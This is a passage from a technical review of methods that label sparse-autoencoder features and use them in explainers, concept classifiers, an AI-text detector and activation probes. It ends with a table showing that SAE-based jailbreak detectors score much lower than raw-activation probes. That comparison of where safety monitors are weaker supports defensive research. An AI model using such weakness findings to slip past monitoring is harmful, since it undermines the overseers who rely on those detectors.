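For features of the 1B model, the adapter and the 27B verbalizer did slightly better than a verbalizer trained on the 1B model, with 18.2% against 17.6% on the train-standard set. For the 4B model they did worse, with 32.8% against 37.6%. Each configuration was trained only once, so the 0.6-point difference for the 1B model could easily be noise. All the models belong to the same family and share a tokenizer.

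### Adding and reversing directions

Meng and colleagues also injected two feature directions at once, each at half the usual strength. Features for river names and overflowing gave "river overflow", and features for love and coffee gave "love of coffee". In these cases, the verbalizer evidently identified both concepts from their sum. The relation between them probably comes from English patterns the verbalizer learned in training, since v₁ + v₂ is the same in either order and can't indicate which concept acts on the other. Injecting features for "dog", "bite" and "man" together would be a harder test, because the most common phrase might not be the right one.

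When Meng and colleagues reversed a direction by replacing α with −α, the labels changed but stayed on a related subject. Features labelled "lessons learned" and "lessons" both became "lesson plan", and two about recent events both became "dates and years". They take this as evidence that the verbalizer responds to how a direction's meaning varies with its sign. However, the correct labels for reversed directions are unknown, because a feature in a standard SAE is either inactive or positive, so the dictionary never uses −v and has no label for it. The verbalizer may be describing these unfamiliar vectors correctly, or it may only be detecting the topic and producing a plausible label.

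The two features about recent events also show that this method doesn't prevent descriptive collision, where different features get nearly the same label. Their ordinary labels are "recent events and time" and "recent events", but their directions are far from duplicates, with a cosine similarity of only 0.178. The examples of joint and reversed injection are all selected cases, and there is no count of how often such tests fail.

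### Training a model to explain its own features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, had already trained explainers on feature directions and tested them more thoroughly in some respects. The target model was Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted each direction in place of a word embedding at the explainer's input, much as LatentQA does with activations. They tested the explainers on 1,550 features not used in training.

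They compared the explainers with two simple baselines. Llama trained to explain itself scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the reference labels. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and inserting the direction into Llama without this training scored 40.1, even when the researchers kept the best of five injection strengths. A large part of the trained explainer's advantage over no training could come from knowing the labels of nearby features. Meng and colleagues report no nearest-neighbour baseline for their verbalizer, whose training and test features come from the same large dictionary.

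Li and colleagues also measured how well each label predicted the feature's activity. The trained explainers scored 45.1 and 45.6, depending on the training method, and the reference labels scored 43.3. The lead is small, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8, but the explainers matched or exceeded the labels they learned from. Training may have averaged out mistakes in the reference labels that vary from feature to feature, since these are hard to predict from a feature's direction. In one case, a feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Its reference label was about "computational or algorithmic processes", while the explainer correctly identified comparisons and contrasts.

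A human review of 100 answers that the judge had scored zero attributed 43.5% of the zero scores to poor reference labels, 18% to features too rarely active to characterise, 11% to the judge, and about 27% to other mistakes by the explainer. Agreement with the reference labels can therefore underestimate how well a direction-based method names features.

The 8B Llama model explained its own features better than Qwen3-8B did, scoring 45.1 against 40.6 on predicting their activity. Llama-3.1-70B scored 39.5 when its map from the 8B model's activations started out random, and 45.2 when the researchers first trained that map on ordinary text. A close match between the two models' activations seems to matter more than the explaining model's size, which may be why the 27B verbalizer did only slightly better than a native one on the smaller Gemma models.

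### Naming visual features by steering

A method not trained on example-based labels would give cleaner evidence about what feature directions contain. Ferrando and colleagues could use one because a vision-language model includes a language model that describes what its image encoder detects. They fed the encoder a blank white image, added a feature direction at every position, and asked the model to describe the image. They also tried a combined method, which adds the direction while the model processes the five images that most activate the feature.

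The test of a label was whether pictures generated from it activated the feature more than random photographs did. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does. Overlap measures how closely the image regions that match the label coincide with those where the feature is active. The methods that use images also received heatmaps showing where the feature was active.

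| Method | AUROC, Gemma 3 | AUROC, InternVL3 | Overlap, Gemma 3 | Overlap, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 0.675 | 0.655 | 0.211 | 0.220 |
| Example images only | 0.791 | 0.775 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.203 | 0.203 |

On AUROC, labels based on the direction alone were worse than labels based on example images, but combining the two gave the best result with both models. The direction therefore carries information that the explainer did not get from the images. Random directions of the same length did substantially worse. Labels improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters. When the example images had heatmaps, the direction alone had slightly better overlap than the combination, although Ferrando and colleagues write that the combination was best on every measure. When they instead hid the inactive parts of the images, the combination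 also led on overlap, by a small margin.

The direction can help correct the mistake about birds and branches, but it had little effect in one comparison. Among 300 features on which the two single methods differed most in overlap, 125 for InternVL3 had a background label from the direction but an animal label from example images with heatmaps. The combined method reduced this to 117. Hiding the inactive parts of the images left only 19 such cases, even without the direction. The comparison treats the direction-based label as correct, so it could not reveal the opposite mistake.

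### Do direction-based labels go deeper?

Meng and colleagues call example-based explanations superficial because they describe what the examples share instead of what the feature represents. A reasonable argument for this is that a feature's direction is what the feature adds to the reconstructed activation, and later layers turn such additions into output. A label based on the direction could therefore capture effects that no set of activating passages would reveal, without picking up irrelevant details from those passages.

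Training works against this advantage because every target label describes what activates a feature. If explainers routinely write "country names" for features that promote the names of capitals, a verbalizer learns to write "country names" too. It may average out random mistakes in the labels, as Li and colleagues' results suggest, but it learns to repeat consistent omissions. Scoring has the same limitation, since a verbalizer that discovered the effect on capitals might disagree with its reference label and lose a point.

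The examples offered in the verbalizer's favour don't show greater depth either. Its labels "forever" and "sometimes" are sharper than Neuronpedia's, but we know this because the words appear in the top passages, so anyone could have written the same labels by looking at the marked tokens. The clearest evidence that a direction contains extra information is the gain from Ferrando and colleagues' combined method, since their vision-language model never trained on feature labels. But that gain is in predicting what activates a feature, so it doesn't show that directions reveal effects on the output.

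### What would an independent test look like?

One independent test would use directions whose meaning is already known. Meissen and colleagues did this with images of synthetic faces. They trained linear probes on labelled attributes, treated each probe's direction as an unnamed concept, and had a language model name it from examples. The generated names scored 85.2% on the detection test, close to the 88.2% for the true names. Researchers could test a verbalizer the same way, using probe directions from a language model and including concepts whose names never appeared in the verbalizer's training labels.

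For ordinary dictionary features, where the true meaning is unknown, the label has to predict something measurable. A language model could write new passages that fit the label, along with near misses, and researchers could check which ones activate the feature. The near misses are important because a generated example can contain more than the label describes. An image generator that draws a bird on a branch also draws the branch, so the wrong label in that example could still pass a test based on generated images. For "introduces contingencies", the near misses would include sentences with "unless" but without "sometimes". To test for collision, researchers could give a reader a passage and the labels of several similar features, then ask which feature is active.

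To test the claim to greater depth, researchers would need to raise the feature's strength in the subject model and check whether a direction-based or an example-based label better predicts how the output changes. Feldhus and Kopf describe such interventions as the most rigorous tests available for labels, and several groups have applied them to example-based labels.

Meng and colleagues report none of these tests for their verbalizer, and they acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness. The activity scores from Li and colleagues come closer to doing so because they compare each label with its feature's behaviour, but their simulator was trained on Neuronpedia labels. A shared benchmark would make methods easier to compare. In November 2025, Feldhus and Kopf called for one that includes model components with agreed "gold" descriptions.

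## Can questions be answered from the named features alone?

A PCD's labels are for the person checking the answer, and the decoder never receives them. In other systems, a general language model answers from the names of the active features, or a classifier has to make its prediction from named concepts. When the answer depends only on words, the reader has the same evidence as the answering model, and the two halves of the system can't develop a code the reader can't understand. But a wrong label misleads both the reader and the model.

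### Reading a list of labels

The simplest design needs no training beyond the dictionary and its labels. The subject model processes a message, the SAE identifies the active features, and a lookup table supplies their labels. A general language model then receives the labels and a question. For the user with brain fog, the labels might be "medical complaints", "requests for advice" and "female pronouns". If a researcher asks whether the subject model assumes the user is a woman, the language model can answer yes and cite "female pronouns", an inference anyone can repeat by reading the list.

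An early interface of this kind, Monitor, used neurons instead of dictionary features. Transluce (2024) published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by a finetuned explainer model with 8 billion parameters. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Monitor let people use them to query and steer the model in ordinary language. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a 2024 NeurIPS talk, Steinhardt describes using Monitor to investigate the errors with decimals such as 9.8 and 9.11. The descriptions could only suggest that dates were involved, and suppressing the date neurons gave stronger evidence.

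Without such a test, sound reasoning from a wrong label can give a false answer. Suppose the feature for the user's assumed gender is labeled "menopause symptoms". A language model reading the list could answer that Llama's activations represent the user as possibly menopausal. Checking that answer against the list would not reveal the error.

### Comparing texts through their features

The best-measured systems of this type analyse large collections of text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest activity of each SAE feature anywhere in the document. This gives a long list of properties that the document has or lacks. To find what is distinctive about one collection, they calculate for each feature i

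d_i = f_i(target) − max f_i(other collections)

where f_i is the share of documents in which the feature is active. They write new labels for the 200 features with the largest differences, and a language model summarises these labels as at most ten hypotheses. A language-model judge then checks each hypothesis against the documents themselves.

On collections with known differences, the judge compared the top five features with the known difference, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for a related property. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice. Jiang and colleagues also compared Grok-4's replies with those of nine other models. Among the differences they checked, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often by 20 percentage points and invited further interaction more often by 46 points. Language models that read the documents directly found smaller differences on average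 and cost two to eight times as much.

The same features can reveal unexpected correlations. Jiang and colleagues measure how often two features occur together with

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always appear together. They keep pairs with a high value whose labels have dissimilar meanings, so that "dog" and "pet" drop out. In one test they hid ten artificial texts among 990 real ones, including Croatian texts full of emojis. The SAE method recovered the planted correlations. A language model given the whole collection found them in some shufflings of the documents and missed them in others.

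This success only partly extends to questions about a model's internal state. Jiang and colleagues are studying what Grok-4 wrote, so a judge can reread the replies to see whether a misleading label made the summary wrong, but nobody can check whether an activation contains a belief about the user by reading it. The labeled features may also leave out the concepts a safety team would most want to find. Only 61,521 of the dictionary's 65,536 features had labels, possibly because Goodfire, which trained the dictionary, had removed many features for harmful content.

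Users can also search the labels. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) arranges the labels of 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small language model, on a map that places similar meanings near each other. A user starts with broad regions and zooms in to find rare features. The paper includes a case study but doesn't measure whether people find what they need. One label it prints describes interface commands "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The markup probably comes from the labelling prompt, which put double angle brackets around each active token. Labelling mistakes like this carry over to the map and to answers based on it.

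### Classifiers built from named concepts

A concept bottleneck classifier uses names differently. It makes a fixed prediction, such as the species of a bird, so researchers can measure exactly how much accuracy the named concepts cost. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, build one from an existing image classifier in five steps:

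1. They train an SAE on the classifier's activations and discard features that are rarely active.
2. GPT-4.1, a commercial multimodal model, names each remaining feature from ten images that activate it and ten that do not. It may not use the names of the classes.
3. GPT-4.1 marks each concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, half of which activate the feature.
4. A new layer learns to predict these marks from the original classifier's activations.
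5. A sparse linear classifier predicts the class from the new layer's scores.

Naming a concept costs about $0.02 and marking images for it costs about $0.14, or about $370 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. To limit the length of an explanation, De Santis and colleagues count the average number of concepts needed to account for 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. A concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score times its weight.

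| Images | Original classifier | About 5 concepts | Average over limits of 5 to 30 | Share of accuracy kept by the SAE's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 76.67% | 73.70% | 74.18% | 98.4% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2018) | 79.37% | 72.75% | 75.51% | 96.1% |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 76.15% | 72.18% | 73.64% | 96.7% |

With about five concepts per explanation, the loss ranges from 3.0 points on birds to 6.6 on skin lesions. These results beat those of the earlier bottleneck models in the comparison, but the lead author acknowledges in MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) that uninterpretable models still do better.

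Part of the remaining accuracy does not come from the names. As a control, De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", had GPT-4.1 mark images for those phrases, and trained the classifier again. The real names did better with three to five concepts per explanation, but the random phrases did about as well with ten or more. If the list of concepts is long enough, a classifier can reconstruct the original activation from almost any set of scores. The ImageNet model has 2,648 concepts for activations of 2,048 numbers, so its main protection against this leakage is the limit on how many concepts can contribute.

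Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, lose much less accuracy, and they do it without having anyone mark images. They start from CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. An SAE finds features in the image vectors, a multimodal model describes the images that activate each one most, and a language model turns the descriptions into candidate concepts and removes those that are not visible or not relevant. An algorithm then picks a set of concepts whose text vectors c_j together reconstruct the image vectors well. For each image I they compute

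I = Σ_j w_j c_j + ε

with only a few non-zero weights w_j, discard the remainder ε, and train a linear classifier on what is left. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the full image vectors. The loss was larger on specialised images, such as skin tumours (81.39% against 83.18%).

In this method the words do constrain the classifier, because different wording gives a different vector c_j. But the weights are chosen to reconstruct the image, and a phrase can help with that even if it doesn't describe the picture accurately. In one correctly classified photograph of a Tibetan terrier, the most influential concept was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". "An animal with a black-tipped tail" ranked highly for both the terrier and a cockerel. Volunteers rated the method's explanations better overall than the alternatives,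 so such cases may be uncommon. Still, the gap of 0.41 points is mainly evidence that the text vectors cover the space of images well. Random phrases would be a useful control here too.

### Does retraining repair a bad label?

De Santis and colleagues retrain because they regard a name as only a hypothesis about what an SAE feature responds to. An earlier design, *Discover-then-Name* (2024), does not retrain. It names each CLIP feature after the closest text vector in a large vocabulary and uses the feature's own activation in the bottleneck, so nothing corrects a wrong name.

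Retraining can make the detector match its name. For example, an explainer labelled the feature for branches as "a bird on a branch". An annotator using that label marks the images that fit it, and a new detector learns to find them. This fixes the mismatch for someone who needs a classifier whose concepts mean what their names suggest.

Replacing the model's concept with the annotator's may be a loss for someone who wants to know how the original classifier works. If that classifier recognised a woodland species partly by the branches behind it, an audit should have exposed that shortcut. The retrained version has a concept for birds instead of branches, and the shortcut no longer appears in the explanation.

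Something similar may have happened with the skin lesions. Some minor concepts for ordinary moles mention skin tone, and De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 read too much into highlighted skin around the mole. A detector trained on marks for skin tone could give the new classifier a property that the original never used.

As a partial safeguard, the pipeline also shows GPT-4.1 the 25 images that most activate the original feature while it marks images, which should pull its marks towards what the feature responds to. On bird attributes with human labels, such reference images raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 65.9% to 69.5%. Showing the images one at a time raised it to 74.0%, but would have cost $9,250 for ImageNet. The human labels are noisy, so the improvement is more informative than the accuracy itself.

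Measuring both how closely the new detector follows the original feature and how well it agrees with independent human labels would show whether it repairs the feature or replaces it.

| Follows the original feature? | Agrees with human marks? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The label was right, or close enough |
| No | Yes | The annotator's concept has replaced the model's |
| Yes | No | The reference images preserved the feature, and the label is still wrong |
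| No | No | The marks were too poor to learn from |

De Santis and colleagues report a third quantity, which is how well the detector agrees with GPT-4.1's marks on new images. The average AUROC is 90.0% for birds and 80.6% for skin lesions. They note that these marks are not ground truth. High agreement shows that the detector learned what GPT-4.1 marked, which is compatible with any of the first three rows.

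### A text detector that people can audit

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) apply named features to language without retraining the detectors. The task is to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a document. They finetune Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, for this task and train SAEs on its activations at four layers. A language model labels each feature. The final classifier is a sparse logistic regression that uses only features with an auto-interp score of at least 0.7.

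They built two more versions from the original Gemma, one with ready-made SAEs and one with SAEs adapted to the detection texts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for texts like those in training and for a test set from other sources. The last column gives the share of AI texts detected on RAID, another benchmark, when the detector wrongly flags 5% of human texts.

| Detector | F1, familiar texts | F1, other sources | Caught on RAID |
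|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned Gemma, no bottleneck | 98.0 | 75.2 | 74.9% |
| Finetuned Gemma, all SAE features | 97.5 | 76.1 | 61.5% |
| Finetuned Gemma, well-labelled features | 96.8 | 75.4 | 64.5% |
| Original Gemma, all SAE features | 91.4 | 88.9 | 86.4% |
| Original Gemma, well-labelled features | 89.4 | 80.9 | 78.6% |
| Original Gemma with adapted SAEs, all features | 92.6 | 92.2 | 85.5% |
| Original Gemma with adapted SAEs, well-labelled features | 91.0 | 92.2 | 84.4% |

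On familiar texts, the finetuned detector performs almost as well when it can use only well-labelled features, but on RAID this restriction makes it catch clearly fewer AI texts. The versions built from the original Gemma do better on unfamiliar texts than the finetuned detector, but this may be due more to the harm done by finetuning than to the benefit of naming features. Dugan and colleagues' claim that the label filter doesn't substantially reduce performance on unfamiliar texts is true of the adapted SAEs, but with the ready-made ones F1 fell by eight points on other sources.

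The logistic regression uses the features' strengths, not their labels, so a person reading the labels has the same evidence as the classifier only if the labels are accurate. Dugan and colleagues tested the labels' accuracy by asking a language model to rewrite a document without the property named in one feature's label. If the label is right, the rewrite should weaken that feature more than the others, and the classifier's output should change by the amount the feature contributed.

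For the finetuned Gemma on general texts, the average shift was 0.25 in the targeted feature and 0.22 in the others when all features were eligible. Among the well-labelled features, the shifts were 0.63 and 0.27. So without the filter, editing a document according to a label changed the labelled feature only slightly more than the others. With the filter, the rank correlation between a feature's expected contribution and the actual change in output rose from 0.54 to 0.62, and on academic peer reviews from 0.69 to 0.80. This is better evidence than a label score alone, because it connects the label to the output. But the same small Gemini model wrote the labels, scored them and rewrote the documents, and a human reader might understand some of the labels differently.

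The labels also let an auditor see what the detector relies on. In peer reviews, one feature for a double colon after a bold heading was active in over 54,000 AI reviews and only 11 human ones. The classifier for general texts built from the original Gemma relied heavily on HTML attributes and software licences, which indicate where a text comes from more than who wrote it. An auditor can remove such a feature if its label is precise. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activity. About half the labels fitted almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

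### What does the answering part receive?

These systems differ in how far the words determine the answer.

| System | What produces the answer, and from what | Effect of rewording a label |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' summaries | A language model, from the labels | Changes the evidence |
| Gong and colleagues' classifier | A linear layer, from weighted text vectors of the labels | Changes a vector |
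| De Santis and colleagues' classifier | A linear layer, from detectors trained on marks | Changes the detector after retraining |
| Dugan and colleagues' detector | Logistic regression, from feature strengths | None, unless the feature fails the filter |
| PCD | A trained decoder, from learned vectors | None |

Only the language model that reads labels works entirely from words. It can still add general knowledge, for instance by guessing a user's gender from a medical topic, but a reader can see that the labels don't support the guess.

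An answer based only on named features can be no better than the vocabulary of feature labels. A PCD's decoder can use a feature even when its label is useless, as it may have done in the Fibonacci example from Huang and colleagues. A language model given only that feature's label, which was about blank tokens, would have had no useful information.

### Where the information is lost

An answer from labels has to survive three steps: activation to features, features to labels, and labels to answer. If each step uses only the output of the one before, then for any property Y

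I(Y; activation) ≥ I(Y; features) ≥ I(Y; labels) ≥ I(Y; answer)

where I is mutual information. No later step can recover what an earlier one lost. De Santis and colleagues' classifier escapes this chain because its concept detectors read the original activations again, and the SAE serves only to propose concepts.

With assumed rates, we can see how moderate losses add up. Suppose the SAE has a feature for the relevant fact in 90% of cases, the label is right in 70% of those, and the language model draws the right conclusion from a right label 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the fact gets through in

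0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57

of cases. A test with yes-or-no questions would make this look better. If the system guessed whenever the chain broke, and half its guesses were right, it would score about 78%.

The errors are probably not independent. A common, concrete concept is likely to have its own feature, a good label and an easy interpretation, while an unusual one may lack all three. Suppose half the questions are easy, with success rates of 1, 0.9 and 1 at the three steps, and half are hard, with rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. The average rates are still 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, but the system recovers the fact in 90% of the easy cases and 32% of the hard ones, or 61% overall. That average is slightly higher than under independence, but it hides how poorly the system does on rare or subtle facts, which are often the ones safety auditors are looking for.

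Redundancy raises the overall rate. If three features carry the same fact and each independently has a 70% chance of a correct label, at least one label is correct 97% of the time, and the overall rate becomes 79%. But explainers often make the same mistake on similar features, so all three may share a misleading label.

In the text detector, each of the first two steps lowered F1 on familiar texts. It fell from 98.0 to 97.5 when the classifier used SAE features, and to 96.8 when the poorly labelled ones were dropped. This was a favourable case, because finetuning had made the property prominent in the activations and the classifier had hundreds of thousands of labelled documents to learn from. Neither advantage applies to a question about what Llama assumes about a particular user.

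## What does a probe gain by starting from dictionary directions?

Labelled examples are scarce for many properties safety researchers care about most, such as deception, but an SAE learns its directions without labelled examples. If one of those directions is already close to the property of interest, a few labelled examples might be enough to turn it into a good detector, and the feature label would help explain what the detector responds to.

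There are four ways to build such a detector. As before, a is the activation and z_i is the strength of feature i.

| Design | Detector | What the labelled examples determine |
|---|---|---|
| One feature as it stands | z_i above a threshold | Which feature to use, and the threshold |
| Sparse weighted sum of features | sigmoid(Σ v_i z_i + c) | Which features to include, and their weights v_i |
| Probe started at a feature direction | sigmoid(w·a + b), where w starts at the feature's direction | How far w moves from its start |
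| Dictionary retrained with a probe | sigmoid(Σ v_i z_i + c), where the features change too | The weights and the features themselves |

*A is for Absorption* (2024) compares two ways of picking a single feature that detects a word's first letter. The first is to train an ordinary probe and take the feature whose encoder row has the highest cosine similarity to it. The second is to train a sparse probe on the features and take the one with the largest positive weight. The two methods gave nearly identical results. Both need labelled examples, and the first also needs a finished probe, so it gives a researcher a feature label but doesn't reduce the number of labelled examples needed.

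A single feature can also miss some instances of its concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature for "mentions of living rooms" that detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all.

A weighted sum can cover such gaps by adding more features. The usual recipe ranks features by

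s_i = | mean of z_i over positive examples − mean of z_i over negative examples |

and keeps the k highest. Logistic regression then fits the weights v_i, with a penalty on Σ|v_i| that sets many of them to zero. The result is a list of features that a person can read and edit.

### When does the starting point matter?

The third design keeps the ordinary linear probe and changes only where its training begins. Whether this helps depends on the training loss. The loss for logistic regression is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best value. If there is a unique optimum, training to convergence reaches it from any starting point. In that case, a probe for the user's assumed gender would end up the same whether it started at a feature for female pronouns or at zero.

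Adding the common penalty μ‖w‖² guarantees a unique optimal w. Without it, the starting point can affect the final w when there are few examples. Each example can move w only along its own activation. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so 20 examples can move w along at most 20 independent directions, and w keeps its starting components in the rest. With so few examples, some direction will usually separate the two classes perfectly. The loss then keeps falling as w grows in length, so no optimum exists. Gradient descent eventually turns w towards the direction with the widest margin, whatever the start, but so slowly that w can keep much of its starting direction after a training run of normal length. Stopping early can also preserve some of the starting direction.

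A researcher can also preserve the start deliberately, with a penalty that pulls the probe towards it. The effect is easiest to see with squared loss, where the probe minimises

(w·x − y)² + λ‖w − w₀‖²

Suppose activations have two numbers and the feature's direction is w₀ = (0.6, 0.8). There is one labelled example, x = (1, 0), with target y = 1, and λ = 1. The first number of w minimises (w₁ − 1)² + (w₁ − 0.6)², so it is 0.8, halfway between 1 and 0.6. The second number doesn't affect the score on this example, so the penalty keeps it at 0.8. The trained probe is therefore w = (0.8, 0.8). If the penalty pulled w towards zero instead of w₀, the trained probe would be (0.5, 0).

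On a new activation (0, 1), the first probe gives a score of 0.8 and the second gives 0. The labelled example contains no information about this case, so the difference comes entirely from the dictionary. If the user's assumed gender does show up along the second direction, the dictionary has supplied information that the probe would otherwise have needed more labels to learn. But if the second direction instead tracks medical complaints, the first probe will give false positives for men with brain fog.

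More data removes the influence of the probe's starting point only in the directions that the data cover. With nine copies of the same example, the first number rises to 0.96, and with 99 copies it rises to 0.996, but the second stays at 0.8. A probe trained on a thousand near-identical conversations therefore depends on its dictionary starting point almost as much as a probe trained on one.

For any set of examples, with activations in the rows of X and targets in y, the solution is

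w = w₀ + (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ(y − Xw₀)

The term y − Xw₀ contains the feature's errors on the labelled examples. Training corrects the feature's direction for those errors and leaves it unchanged if there are none. The larger the correction, the less well the feature's label describes the probe. In the small example, the probe ends up 8 degrees from the feature's direction, while the probe penalised towards zero ends up 53 degrees away. A large λ keeps the label accurate but limits how much the labelled examples can correct the feature when it is wrong.

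### A comparison on 113 datasets

Nearly all published comparisons test the sparse weighted sum. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest one, collecting 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly studied Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The probes read the activation at the last token of each text, and the SAE probes used 16 or 128 features from dictionaries of up to about a million.

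They tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good alternatives. The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on a separate test set. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options. Choosing the method on the test set would have favoured the larger set of methods.

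With up to 1,024 training examples per task, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance because a method sometimes wins on validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected the advantage of SAEs to appear under harder conditions, so they varied three of them:

| Condition | Range tested | Average gain from adding SAE probes |
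|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | None |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | None |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | None |

Label noise corrupts the validation data too, so for that condition the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They made the same comparison on eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, and the SAE probes often generalised worse. When data were scarce or classes were imbalanced, the procedure selected SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets at some settings, so these probes had many opportunities to improve the results.

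One result suggests how a dictionary could help with bad labels. The output of a single feature for ungrammatical text, tested on a standard set of sentences labelled for grammar, often differed from the official labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the official label for 25% of them. Measured against the corrected labels, the single feature was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than both a 128-feature probe and ordinary logistic regression. This is probably because a feature learned without labels can't absorb labelling errors, and a detector with just one feature has little capacity to learn them afterwards. However, logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences, so finding the problem didn't require an SAE.

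### Are the dictionaries to blame?

A dictionary could help a probe in principle. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that a concept can be a direction in activations and still be hard to read with a linear probe, because other concepts overlap with it. In their example, 100 of a million concepts are active at once. Recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with a method that exploits sparsity, but about 20,000 with a linear readout. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the sparse method but not for the linear readout.

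In artificial data with known concepts, a sparse search using the true dictionary recovered new combinations of concepts almost perfectly. SAEs failed, and replacing their encoder with the same search did not bring them up to that accuracy. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute this to the learned dictionaries, whose directions were substantially wrong. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, a sparse search with a dictionary learned by an older method was the only unsupervised approach that beat probes on raw activations. So the negative result of Kantamneni and colleagues may apply to current SAEs more than to sparse dictionaries in general. Because SAE directions can be wrong, a probe initialized at one could also start in the wrong place.

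### Where SAE probes did better

At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, obtained more favourable results with GPT-4o. Their tasks were detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 features and recorded each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text:

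m_i = max over tokens t of z_(i,t)

A logistic regression then used about 1,000 of these values. This SAE probe generally outperformed a raw probe on the last token. Another method needed fewer labels but more computation at run time. It appended a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and probed the activation at the end of the prompt. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend SAE probes when training data is plentiful but there is no computation to spare for extra prompts.

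Part of the SAE probe's advantage comes from reading every token. Taking each feature's maximum across tokens records whether a concept appears anywhere in the text. The individual numbers in a raw activation rarely mean anything on their own, so taking their maximum makes little sense, and Tillman and Mossing found that it didn't help raw probes. The results on film reviews support this explanation. The last token seems to carry most of the signal there, and with few examples the pooled SAE probe did worse than a raw probe that read only that token.

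A raw probe can learn to read all the tokens in another way. An attention probe computes

score = Σ_t softmax_t(a_t·q) (a_t·v)

where the vector q learns which tokens to read and v learns what to look for in them. Kantamneni and colleagues tested one on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes restricted to the last token beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. Pooled SAE probes won on 19.6% when the baselines could read only the last token, but on 8.7% once the baselines included attention probes. Tillman and Mossing did not test attention probes, so their comparison may overstate what the dictionary contributes.

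The same doubt applies to *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025). On safety-related classification tasks, their SAE features reached a macro F1 score (the average F1 across classes) above 0.8 and outperformed both the model's hidden states and simple word counts. Reducing each feature to active or inactive maintained or improved performance. Kantamneni and colleagues note that Gallifant and Chen's baselines used a single token, and they found no significant benefit when they tested on-or-off features themselves.

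Pooling cannot explain the result in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, because the task was to classify each token separately. The Japanese company Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the researchers trained the detectors on artificial messages and tested them on real ones. SAE probes on Llama 3.1 8B lost less recall between artificial and real messages than raw or attention probes did, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. These probes matched the recall of a small language model finetuned for the task when exact boundaries were required, but did worse than that model when partial matches counted.

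Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier work, including the larger shift between training and test data, the Japanese text and the smaller dictionary. The language may matter, since the SAE probes had no advantage on English text alone when the test data resembled the training set. Dictionary size is less convincing as a general explanation, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that it made little difference on their tasks. The choice of classifier may also have contributed. The SAE probe was a random forest, and the raw probe used boosted trees, which had worked best for it. Both split on one input at a time, which suits features with separate meanings better than the numbers of a raw activation.

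### What gets lost in jailbreak detection?

SAE probes can do much worse than probes on raw activations at detecting jailbreaks. In *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, Rahman compared eight detection methods on six datasets and four models.

| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
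| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

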